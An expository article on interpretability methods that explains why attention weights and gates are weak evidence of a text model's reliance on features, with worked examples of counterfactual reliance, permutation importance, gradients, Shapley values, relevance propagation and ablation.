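# What attention weights and their changes during training show about a text model's reliance on features

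## Attention weights, kinds of input and training

Many neural networks that process text compute weights over their input. The best known are attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Each position in the text has one, and it sets how much of that position's vector (its list of numbers inside the network) enters a weighted sum. Other networks learn a weight for a whole kind of input, such as a word's spelling as opposed to its entry in a vocabulary table. Researchers can read these weights directly from a network and record them repeatedly during training. When the weight on an input rises, they often infer that the model has come to rely on that input more. Roughly, a model relies on a feature of the input if its output would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same.

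Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, describe a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) that processes one sentence at a time and keeps a memory of vectors that stand for earlier sentences. Every layer that reads from this memory multiplies what it reads by one learned number, the memory gate, before adding the result to the rest of its calculation. The gates rose quickly early in training and more slowly afterwards, and they ended higher in the deeper layers. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland took this to mean that the deeper layers rely more on memory. They also pointed to a second experiment, in which they stopped the training signal of later sentences from reaching back through the memory. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by a large amount, from 29.8 to 35.0. Because the altered model still read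 from its memory, the experiment shows that the memory vectors need this training signal, but it does not show how far the finished model's predictions depend on them.

Other recent papers interpret gates similarly. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a gate value near 1 at a given word as "signifying a strong reliance" on the model's memory. *Retrievit* (2026) tracks a gate between two streams of one network and reports activity in all layers midway through training that persists only in the deeper layers. It is more cautious, adding that the timing and size of these values may vary with the starting values and training settings.

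There are good reasons to infer a model's reliance on an input from its attention weight. A weight multiplies a vector, and a weight of exactly 0 removes that vector from the sum, so at that extreme the weight does match its effect. Training also adjusts the network to reduce its errors, so a rising weight looks like a sign that the input was helping. Attention weights are also convenient, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of stored numbers one by one, whereas attention supplies one number per word, which a researcher can show as shading over the text. Judging how well these reasons hold up requires following the calculation.

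### From text to hidden states

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector that is often a few hundred numbers long. At this stage the word *bank* has the same vector in every sentence.

The network's next part, the encoder, turns the embeddings into hidden states, with one vector h_l for each position l. Each vector also reflects the context. In older systems the encoder is usually a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order and carries a state from each to the next. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much to pass on. Rei, Crichton and Pyysalo (2016), in *Attending to Characters in Neural Sequence Labeling Models*, use the standard two-way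 arrangement, in which one LSTM runs forwards through the sentence, another runs backwards, and the network joins their vectors at each position.

A hidden state therefore mixes information about a word with information about its neighbours. In *not wonderful*, the state at *wonderful* can already carry the negation. Attention in such a network weights hidden states, so a weight of 0 on *not* would not keep the information about *not* out of the prediction.

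### Scores, softmax, weighted sum, output

Attention came into text processing through machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it. Hu (2018), in *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems*, describes recurrent networks as forgetful, and these systems translated long sentences less well. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept all the hidden states and had the network compute a new weighted average of them for each word it produced. Between otherwise comparable systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

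The same mechanism works in a classifier, where it is easier to follow because there is only one output. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, set out the standard version for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive. A small network turns each hidden state h_l into a score a_l, which can be any number. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

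α_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The weighted sum of the hidden states is the context vector, c = Σ α_l h_l. A last vector of parameters, W, turns it into a single number, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes that number into a probability. Multiplying c by W gives the same result as multiplying each hidden state by W and then adding up, so the whole classifier fits on one line:

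p = σ(Σ α_l W·h_l)

Each position thus has its own term in the sum, the attention weight α_l times the quantity W·h_l, which is positive when the hidden state at that position favours a positive verdict. Take the review *a wonderful film*, with invented values for the scores and for W·h:

| Word | Score a | exp(a) | Attention weight α | W·h | α × W·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
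| wonderful | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 1.96 |

The sigmoid of 1.96 is 0.88, so the classifier gives the review an 88 per cent chance of being positive.

Snell and colleagues note that the attention weights are close to uniform early in training. With a weight of one third on each word and the same values of W·h, the sum would be 0.97 and the probability 0.72. If nothing else changed, the rise of the weight on *wonderful* from 0.33 to 0.67 would account for the whole move from 72 to 88 per cent. But if W·h for *wonderful* fell from 3.0 to 1.5 over the same period, its term in the sum would be 1.0 both before and after, even though its weight had doubled.

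### Parameters, attention weights and gates

The word "weight" has at least three uses in this field, and it is easy to slide between them.

Engineers often call a network's parameters its weights. These are the stored numbers that training adjusts: the embedding table, the LSTM's internal parameters and the vector W. After training, they stay the same for every input text.

The network computes attention weights afresh for each text rather than storing them, so the attention weight on *wonderful* has no single value. A reported rise in that weight during training is based on either one fixed text or an average over many, and the two methods can give different results.

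A kind-of-input weight sets how much one representation of the text enters the combined vector, alongside another representation of the same text. The plainest example is in Miyamoto and Cho (2016), in *Gated Word-Character Recurrent Language Model*. Their model has two vectors for every word. One, x_word, comes from a vocabulary table; the other, x_char, comes from an LSTM that runs over the word's letters. A gate g between 0 and 1 mixes them:

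x = (1 − g)·x_word + g·x_char

With g = 0.25, the result is three quarters of the word vector plus one quarter of the character vector. The network uses a sigmoid to calculate g from the word vector alone, so a given word has the same gate value in every context. The design is attractive because a rare or unknown word has a poor table entry, but the character vector can still draw on its spelling.

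Gates differ between networks, so a reader has to check which kind a graph shows. Rei and colleagues use a separate gate for each dimension of the vector, and they also call this mechanism attention. Their gate multiplies the word vector, so a high value means more weight on the word vector and less on the spelling, the reverse of the convention in Miyamoto and Cho. The gate in *Retrievit* is a parameter, one stored number per layer, and does not depend on the input. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland's memory gate is also a stored number, but it can exceed 1 and is not paired with a 1 − g term that shrinks as it grows.

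Designers also choose a gate's starting value. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, trained the same model three times, with memory gates that started nearly closed (about 0.05), half open (0.5) or nearly open (about 0.95). A gate that starts at 0.05 has little room to fall, which is one reason to take the caution in *Retrievit* seriously.

### Transformers

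In 2017 the recurrent encoder began to give way to a design with attention at every stage, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) called the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each position attends to the other positions in the same text. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from the current vector at each position. The query represents the information sought for that position, the key is matched against queries, and the value holds the information passed on if the match is good. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights as before. The network then multiplies each value vector by its weight and passes the sum to the next step.

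One such unit, with its own parameters for making queries, keys and values, is called a head. The original transformer had 8 heads in each attention step and 6 layers in its encoder. For a ten-word sentence, with one token per word, each of the encoder's 48 heads produces 10 attention distributions, for a total of 480. A researcher who wants a single measure of the attention on a word has to choose among these or average them. Each layer also adds the output of its attention step to the vector it received, so information at a position can move forward without being weighted by attention. The recurrent classifier has only one distribution and one sum, so findings about it do not automatically apply to transformers.

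### Gradient descent and checkpoints

Training begins from mostly random parameters. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how little probability the network gave to the correct answers. The training program then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this process is called gradient descent. Vaswani and colleagues trained their basic model for 100,000 steps.

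Gradient descent changes attention weights indirectly, by updating the parameters that produce the attention scores. In the same step, it updates the embeddings, the encoder and the output vector W. Both α and W·h therefore change throughout training, so W·h could plausibly fall while α rises, as supposed above. A curve of α alone would not show that fall.

Researchers study such changes by saving checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at particular steps, and running the same texts through each copy. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compares a model's word vectors at step 20,000 with those at the final checkpoint, step 142,000. Many linguistic features were clearest in the vectors after about 15 per cent of training, but the vectors kept changing afterwards, with inflected forms of rare nouns drawing closest together.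 The vectors that attention weights multiply can therefore keep changing long after one measure of them has levelled off.

### From alignment to explanation

Researchers have read attention weights as reasons for a model's output since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights from their translation model as a grid of English against French words and said that it showed which source positions "were considered more important" for each word of the translation. The grids look convincing. For *European Economic Area*, the strong weights run in reverse order, as the French *zone économique européenne* requires. When the model translated *the man* as *l'homme*, it put weight on both English words while producing *l'*, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

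Two years later, the idea was common enough to state in passing. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention is an important means of explaining how neural networks work, but they limited the claim to tasks in which parts of the input correspond to parts of the output, such as translation or summarisation. The condition is substantial because a bilingual reader can compare a translation model's attention weights with the words that actually correspond, but there is no such alignment for judging whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace (2019) left the condition out when they quoted the sentence as the common view in *Attention is not Explanation*, whose title became one side of a dispute.

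Researchers have continued to state the general claim as fact. According to *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a higher attention weight means that the source token contributes more to the prediction. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication" of a vector's relative importance. To find out which words mattered to their own sentiment classifiers, Li and colleagues erased a word from the input and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct label changed. They did not use attention weights for this.

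## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Li and colleagues erased words from reviews to compare what a model did with what it would have done on a slightly different text. They were testing what philosophers call counterfactual dependence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, starts from David Lewis's 1973 version, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Researchers can easily observe both cases in a neural network by running it again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with people or economies.

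Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x, and let x[z′] be the same text with the feature's value changed to z′. The model's reliance on the feature for this text is then the expected size of the change in output:

R(x) = E |f(x) − f(x[z′])|

where E is the average over the replacement values. Take *a wonderful film* again, which the invented classifier called positive with a probability of 88 per cent. Replace *wonderful* with *short*, and suppose that *short* has an attention score of 1 and a W·h of 0, while the values for the other words stay as they were. The sum falls from 1.96 to −0.07 and the probability to 48 per cent, so the reliance on the adjective is 40 percentage points. That figure includes every consequence of the swap, among them the extra attention that now goes to *film*.

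With *superb* as the replacement, the change would have been close to zero. A statement about reliance is therefore incomplete without the alternatives that were compared. Keeping everything else the same can also be difficult in text, since changing a review's length, for example, requires adding or deleting words.

### Reliance over a dataset

One review says little about a model's general habits. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance for a whole population of examples as a ratio of two average losses:

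MR = e_switch / e_orig

Here e_orig is the model's ordinary loss, and e_switch is its loss when each example keeps its correct label and all its other features but takes the value of the feature in question from another example, drawn at random. The swap makes the feature uninformative about the label while leaving each value as common as before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model uses the feature backwards, for instance by counting a word as praise when it mostly accompanies complaints. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference between the two losses in place of the ratio. The choice can matter because a rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a higher ratio than a rise from 0.40 to 0.60, but a much smaller difference.

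A model can rely heavily on a feature for a single input but very little over a whole dataset. If *unwatchable* appears in one review in a thousand, it may determine the verdict on that review and hardly affect the average loss. Or suppose a classifier's output changes with the weekday that a review mentions, when the weekday is unrelated to the correct verdict and to the rest of the text. Every such output depends on the weekday, but the model reliance is exactly 1 because swapping one uninformative value for another doesn't change the average loss. The meaning of a reported figure therefore depends on whether it measures changes in the output or in the loss.

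### Predictive, available, readable and heavily weighted features

A feature can predict the label perfectly without affecting the model. Suppose all the long reviews in a collection are negative. A classifier that averages the table entries of the words gives the same output for a review as for two copies of it joined together, so length itself doesn't affect its output.

Real cases are less clear-cut. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets left giveaways, such as the word *no* in contradictions. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a transformer on the hypotheses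 alone and got 70 per cent accuracy, against 91 per cent for the full model, which was given both sentences. To test whether the full model also mostly ignored the premise, they took 300 examples likely to contain giveaways and edited only the premise, so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis *A little girl is riding her ox in a desert*, they moved the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara. The full model gave the new correct answer in 76 to 90 per cent of cases for five of the six possible changes of label, but in only 42 per cent when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. Its predictions therefore did not depend on the giveaways alone, though the giveaways may still have had some effect.

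Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing the premise with one from a random example, and applied it to ten datasets across four tasks. How much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the replaced part as its prompt included more worked examples, though its accuracy improved, so accuracy is a poor guide to reliance.

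Whether a model takes up a feature depends on both the feature's predictivity and its availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define predictivity as how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability as how easily a model can extract it from the input. A model may not rely on a feature even if it is highly available. The word *Tuesday* has its own entry in the embedding table and is as easy to extract as *wonderful*, but if it is equally common in praise and complaint, training does not consistently push a sentiment classifier to use it.

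Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two features. The core feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut feature agreed equally often or less often, but the researchers made it more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. With enough amplification, the networks favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with a nonlinear function (ReLU or tanh) between the layers than in purely linear networks, which were relatively unbiased.

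Their theory for very wide two-layer networks, which involves some approximations, shows how the two properties trade off. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features however much one is amplified. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the feature's average in each class to the midpoint between the classes. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 70 per cent to μ = 0.52. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is about 2.4 times the other's. Their realistic tests all used images, mainly photographs of birds against different backgrounds and of celebrities' faces, and they left other domains to later work.

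Another image experiment shows that a network can make almost no use of a feature that perfectly predicts the label. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two pictures, a coat or dress at the bottom and a second picture on top, each of which matched the label every time. When the top picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, blanking it out left accuracy at 99 per cent. When it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier, accuracy fell to about 51 per cent, roughly chance.

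Information can also be present in a model's internal vectors without affecting what the model does next. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context. A probe given BERT's vector for a word could tell whether a phrase began there with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. They then removed from the vectors every direction that let a linear probe make this distinction, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in the same way cut it to 61.9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries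 in earlier layers, so the finding applies only to the last step from vector to word. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) has since compared removal methods that take out more of the target property and distort the rest less.

The same gap appears in a much larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered to both a truthfulness probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

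A model can put a high attention weight on a word without relying on which word it is. A review classifier, for example, might put an attention weight of 0.6 on the film's title, with the same attention score and a W·h of 0 for every title. Replacing *Vertigo* with *Psycho* would then change nothing, so the model does not rely on which film the review is about. It does rely on the presence of a title, because if the title is deleted, softmax shares out the 0.6 among the other words. If *wonderful* had a weight of 0.3 and a W·h of 3.0, and the remaining words had a W·h of 0, the deletion would raise the weight on *wonderful* to 0.75 and the probability from 71 to 90 per cent.

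A high attention weight sometimes does coincide with reliance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets. At each closing bracket, the second layer put about 98 per cent or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking that connection cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. A probe could also read the depth of nesting from the vectors, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Further tests suggested, however, that such directions help to compute where the attention goes. The task suits attention unusually well because each answer depends on a single earlier token.

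### Duplicates, negation and constants

Mueller's main worry about counterfactual tests comes from a stock example in philosophy. Two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still break if one rock were taken away, so the break seems to depend on neither rock.

Suppose a text model classifies a review as positive if it contains *wonderful* or *superb*, and the review contains both. The prediction stays the same if either word is deleted, but not if both are. A classifier that adds up evidence can behave in nearly the same way. If each word adds 4 to the log-odds that the review is positive and the rest of the text adds nothing, the probability is 99.97 per cent with both words, 98.2 with one and 50 with neither. It is sensible to conclude that a model can rely on a set of features as well as on a single one, and that for this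 review it relies on the pair.

Deletion is also only one way to alter a feature. Mueller recommends adding the suspected cause where it is absent, and in the either-one model, inserting *superb* into a review with neither word does flip the verdict. The swap that Fisher and colleagues use both adds and removes features, so it would detect this effect. But if the two words always occur together in the data, the swap can create a review with only one of them, which the model would never receive in practice. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which swaps values only between examples that agree on all the other features. For perfect duplicates it gives exactly 1, which is correct because this version measures only how much the model uses information that the feature alone supplies.

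It is unclear how often exact duplication arises in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in these models, and that causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Researchers had, however, found backup components that take over when another component is disabled.

Negation raises a different difficulty. Suppose an idealised classifier gives these scores, with positive numbers for praise:

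| | *good* | *bad* |
|---|---|---|
| without *not* | +2 | −2 |
| with *not* | −2 | +2 |

Deleting *not* raises the score of *not good* by 4 and lowers the score of *not bad* by 4. Across equal numbers of the two phrases, these changes average to zero even though every verdict depends on *not*, which is why the definition of R(x) uses the absolute size of the change. Replacing *not good* with *bad* changes two words at once but leaves the score at −2. Whether *not* raises or lowers the score depends on the word next to it, and no single number for *not* can express that dependence.

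Now suppose that every review ends with the same end marker, and that its term always adds 0.5 to the sum. Deleting the term would tip some borderline reviews from positive to negative. But it cannot explain why the model calls one review positive and another negative, since both receive the same 0.5. It moves the threshold, which a fixed parameter could do equally well. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula that makes the point for a linear model, f = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, with squared error as the loss:

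MR = 1 + (2β₁ / e_orig) · [Cov(Y, X₁) − β₂ Cov(X₁, X₂)]

Y is the correct answer, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together and is zero if either never varies. If X₁ is constant, the model reliance is therefore 1, however large the coefficient β₁ is. Similarly, when a model chooses among several answers, an amount added equally to every answer's score cancels out, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

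### Trained and retrained models

Another common procedure is to train a model twice, with and without the feature, and compare the losses. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, because the training algorithm is all the two models have in common. They point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. Suppose that *wonderful* and *superb* always occur together and that a trained model uses only *wonderful*. A model retrained without that word would learn to use *superb* and do just as well, even though the first model relied completely on *wonderful*.

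An unchanged loss after retraining is therefore not evidence that the original model didn't use the feature. A clear rise in loss is more informative. If the original model hadn't used the feature, retraining could in principle have produced the same model, so a much higher loss suggests that the original did use it, unless the second training run went badly. Training a model on part of the input and finding that this part is enough, as with the hypothesis-only classifiers, has the same limitation as an unchanged loss. Those classifiers reached 70 per cent accuracy without ever receiving a premise, but, as Elazar and colleagues note in their work on swapped premises, they are different models from the one in question.

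Models trained on identical inputs can be equally accurate yet rely on a feature to different degrees. Fisher and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest model reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. If the highest value is low, no accurate model of that type relies much on the feature, and if the lowest is high, all of them must. If the range is wide, the feature's usefulness does not determine how much a particular model relies on it. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models and some others, but computing it for neural networks remained an open problem, so researchers must measure each trained network separately.

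## How reliance on a feature is measured

Researchers measure what a trained network relies on by changing the text, the vectors inside the network or the data it learns from, and recording how the output changes. What the result means depends on which of these they change. A good test case is the either-one classifier from the discussion of duplicates, which outputs 1 if a review contains *wonderful* or *superb* and 0 otherwise. The review used here contains both words.

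### Deleting, permuting and editing words

Leave-one-out deletion removes one word at a time. The score of word i is

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x∖i)

where x∖i is the text without that word. The score answers a narrow question: how would this output change if this word alone were missing? For a review of 200 words, the researcher has to run the network 201 times. In the either-one classifier, *wonderful* and *superb* both score 1 − 1 = 0, although the verdict depends entirely on the pair. Deleting words two at a time would reveal this, at the cost of 19,900 further runs, and a set of three duplicates would still escape. Long generated answers add another difficulty. As Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, part of the prompt's influence on a late word passes through words that the model generated earlier, and scores that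 link each generated word only to the prompt leave this out.

Permutation estimates the difference version of model reliance. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the examples of a dataset and measures the rise in the average loss L:

VI_j = (1/N) Σ_n [L(y_n, f(x_n with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_n, f(x_n))]

Fisher and colleagues combine each example's feature value with the remaining features of every other example, which makes n(n − 1) pairs for n examples. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a single random shuffle.

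Suppose *wonderful* and *superb* both occur in every positive review and no negative one, and half of the reviews are positive. Shuffling *wonderful* puts it into half of the negative reviews. The either-one classifier then gets those reviews wrong, so its error rate rises from 0 to 25 per cent. Shuffling *superb* does the same. Permutation therefore detects a dependence that deletion missed. The ratio of the two losses is not useful here because the original loss is 0. But all of the errors occur on reviews that contain only one of the two words, and the original data include no such reviews.

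Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values, is generally unreliable when features are correlated. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, for example, it has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women after a shuffle. They simulated data in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the true importance of each feature was known. Five features had a weight of 1. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation ranked those two above the other three in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct in linear models. It went wrong in the more flexible models because they had to extrapolate to combinations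 with no nearby training examples, where their outputs can be far from the truth.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose converting each feature to a bell-shaped scale, then shuffling only the part of it that the other features do not predict. They prove that the new examples follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another. This method suits columns of numbers, but for text, somebody has to write the plausible alternative.

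Reliance on a feature can be measured with minimally edited counterfactual texts. A person or a language model changes one feature of each text with as few edits as possible, keeping the result natural to read. The researcher then reports the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the model's output, x is the original text and x′ is the edited text, or the share of pairs in which the output changes as it should. Srikanth and Rudinger used 300 premises edited in this way. The method can test features that no single word carries, such as who did what to whom. Its weakness is that the result depends on which alternatives the editors choose. They may also unintentionally change a text's length or tone, which may affect the output. Because editing by hand is slow, samples tend to be small. With 300 pairs, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points.

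### Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient gives a score for every word in a single backward pass. The calculation is the same as in training, except that it measures how the output would respond to a slight change in the input instead of the parameters. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, represent each word as a vector with a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient ∇f(x) then has one entry for every word that could stand at that position, and they use the length of this gradient vector as the score. They also test a version that multiplies the input by the gradient, which keeps only the entry for the word actually there.

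A gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a word's representation, which is not the same as replacing the word with another. The gradient can be close to 0 even where replacing the word would have a large effect, because the output has levelled off. The either-one classifier has no gradient, but a smooth version of it does. Let a and b be the presence of the two words, each running from 0 to 1, and let f = a + b − ab. The slopes with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, so when both words are present, both gradient scores are 0, as they are with deletion.

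Integrated gradients deal with levelling off by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/k) Σ_{m=1..k} ∂f(b + (m/k)(x − b)) / ∂x_i

If the baseline contains neither word, the slope for each word falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path, so each word's score is the average slope, ½. With k = 50 steps, the number Madsen and colleagues used, each score comes to 0.49. Apart from this small error, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

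The scores depend on the baseline, however. If the baseline is a black image, for example, every black pixel scores 0, even if the network recognises an object by its black outline. In text, the points along the path are mixtures of word vectors and baseline vectors that no sentence could produce. Fifty steps also take about 50 times as much computation as one gradient, and Madsen and colleagues found that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

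Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is its average effect when somebody adds the n words one at a time, over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words. The two duplicates can be added in only two orders. If *wonderful* comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and *superb* adds nothing. If *superb* comes first, the reverse happens. Each word therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, whereas deletion gives each word 0. Both values are correct, but deletion measures what a word adds to a text that has all the other words, while the Shapley value also averages over texts that lack some of them.

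The averaging in Shapley values can hide reliance. In the idealised negation classifier, *good* scores +2 and *not good* scores −2. Suppose that *not* alone and an empty text both score 0. Adding *good* first raises the score by 2, and adding it after *not* lowers the score by 2, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet replacing *good* with *bad* in *not good* would change the score by 4.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. Practical versions sample from them or use shortcuts. Most subsets are fragments unlike ordinary text, and Borgonovo and colleagues point out that SHAP, the best-known way of estimating Shapley values, has the same extrapolation problem as permutation.

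### Relevance propagation compared with deletion

Because deletion takes one run per word, researchers have looked for quicker approximations to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each input to a layer receives a share in proportion to the amount it added to that layer's output:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

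Here z_ij is the value of input i times the parameter that connects it to output j, and R_j is the relevance that output j has already received. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The shares that reach the words add up to the original score.

Attention is hard to handle with this method because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by value vectors, all of which depend on the text. A recent version called AttnLRP gives each factor in a product half of the relevance. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. If the program calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ receives 12 and x₁ and x₂ receive 6 each. If it calculates x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ receives 12 and the others receive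 6 each. Deletion, which here means setting an input to 0, gives each input a score of 24 in either case, because the function is the same.

They then built two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had identical parameters and no softmax, and differed only in this order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, where 1 would mean full agreement. Their correlations with the deletion scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave scores that agreed perfectly between the two networks but had a correlation of −0.37 with the deletion scores, so a method can be consistent and still be a poor substitute for deletion.

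Real transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so You and colleagues also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews). The figures are average correlations with leave-one-out deletion:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout (multiplies the attention weights of successive layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
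| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and passes all the relevance back through the value vectors, in proportion to weight times value. On SST, this simpler rule agreed with deletion much better than AttnLRP did, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the difference to how AttnLRP handles softmax. It uses the slope at the current attention scores, which can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing a word.

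Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in deletion scores. But deletion is an imperfect standard, and some of the disagreement may come from its flaws. For example, when two features are duplicates, deletion gives both a score of 0, while integrated gradients give each ½. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. When You and colleagues removed words in order of their scores and tracked the output, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST.

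### Changing the vectors inside a network

Ablation extends deletion to a part of the network, such as one attention head. The researcher replaces its output vector a with another vector ã and measures f(a) − f(ã). In zero ablation, ã is 0. In mean ablation, it is the average of a over a dataset. In resampling ablation, it is the value of a for another text chosen at random.

These replacements can give different results for the same component, so figures from different kinds of ablation are not comparable. For example, if the end marker adds 0.5 to every review's score, zero ablation lowers every score by 0.5. Mean and resampling ablation change nothing, because the average and every other text's value are also 0.5. These two methods are therefore better at finding components that help to distinguish one text from another. Suppose instead that a head adds 3 to the score for praise and subtracts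 3 for complaint, and that the two are equally common. Mean ablation then inserts 0, a value that the head never produces, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Resampling inserts a value that does occur, but putting a complaint's −3 into a review full of praise lowers the score by 6 instead of 3, because it adds evidence of complaint as well as removing the evidence of praise.

All three kinds of ablation measure reliance on a component, which is the same as reliance on a feature only if the researcher knows what the component carries. Activation patching gets closer to features by using a pair of texts that differ in one respect, such as *a wonderful film* and *a dreadful film*. The researcher runs the network on both, copies one internal vector from the first run into the second, and calculates how much of the difference in output this restores:

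P = (f_patched − f_second) / (f_first − f_second)

If the scores are 3 for *wonderful* and −3 for *dreadful*, and the patch raises the score for *dreadful* to 1.5, then P = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Patching shows where in the network the difference between the two texts affects the score, but it gives no information about features that both texts share.

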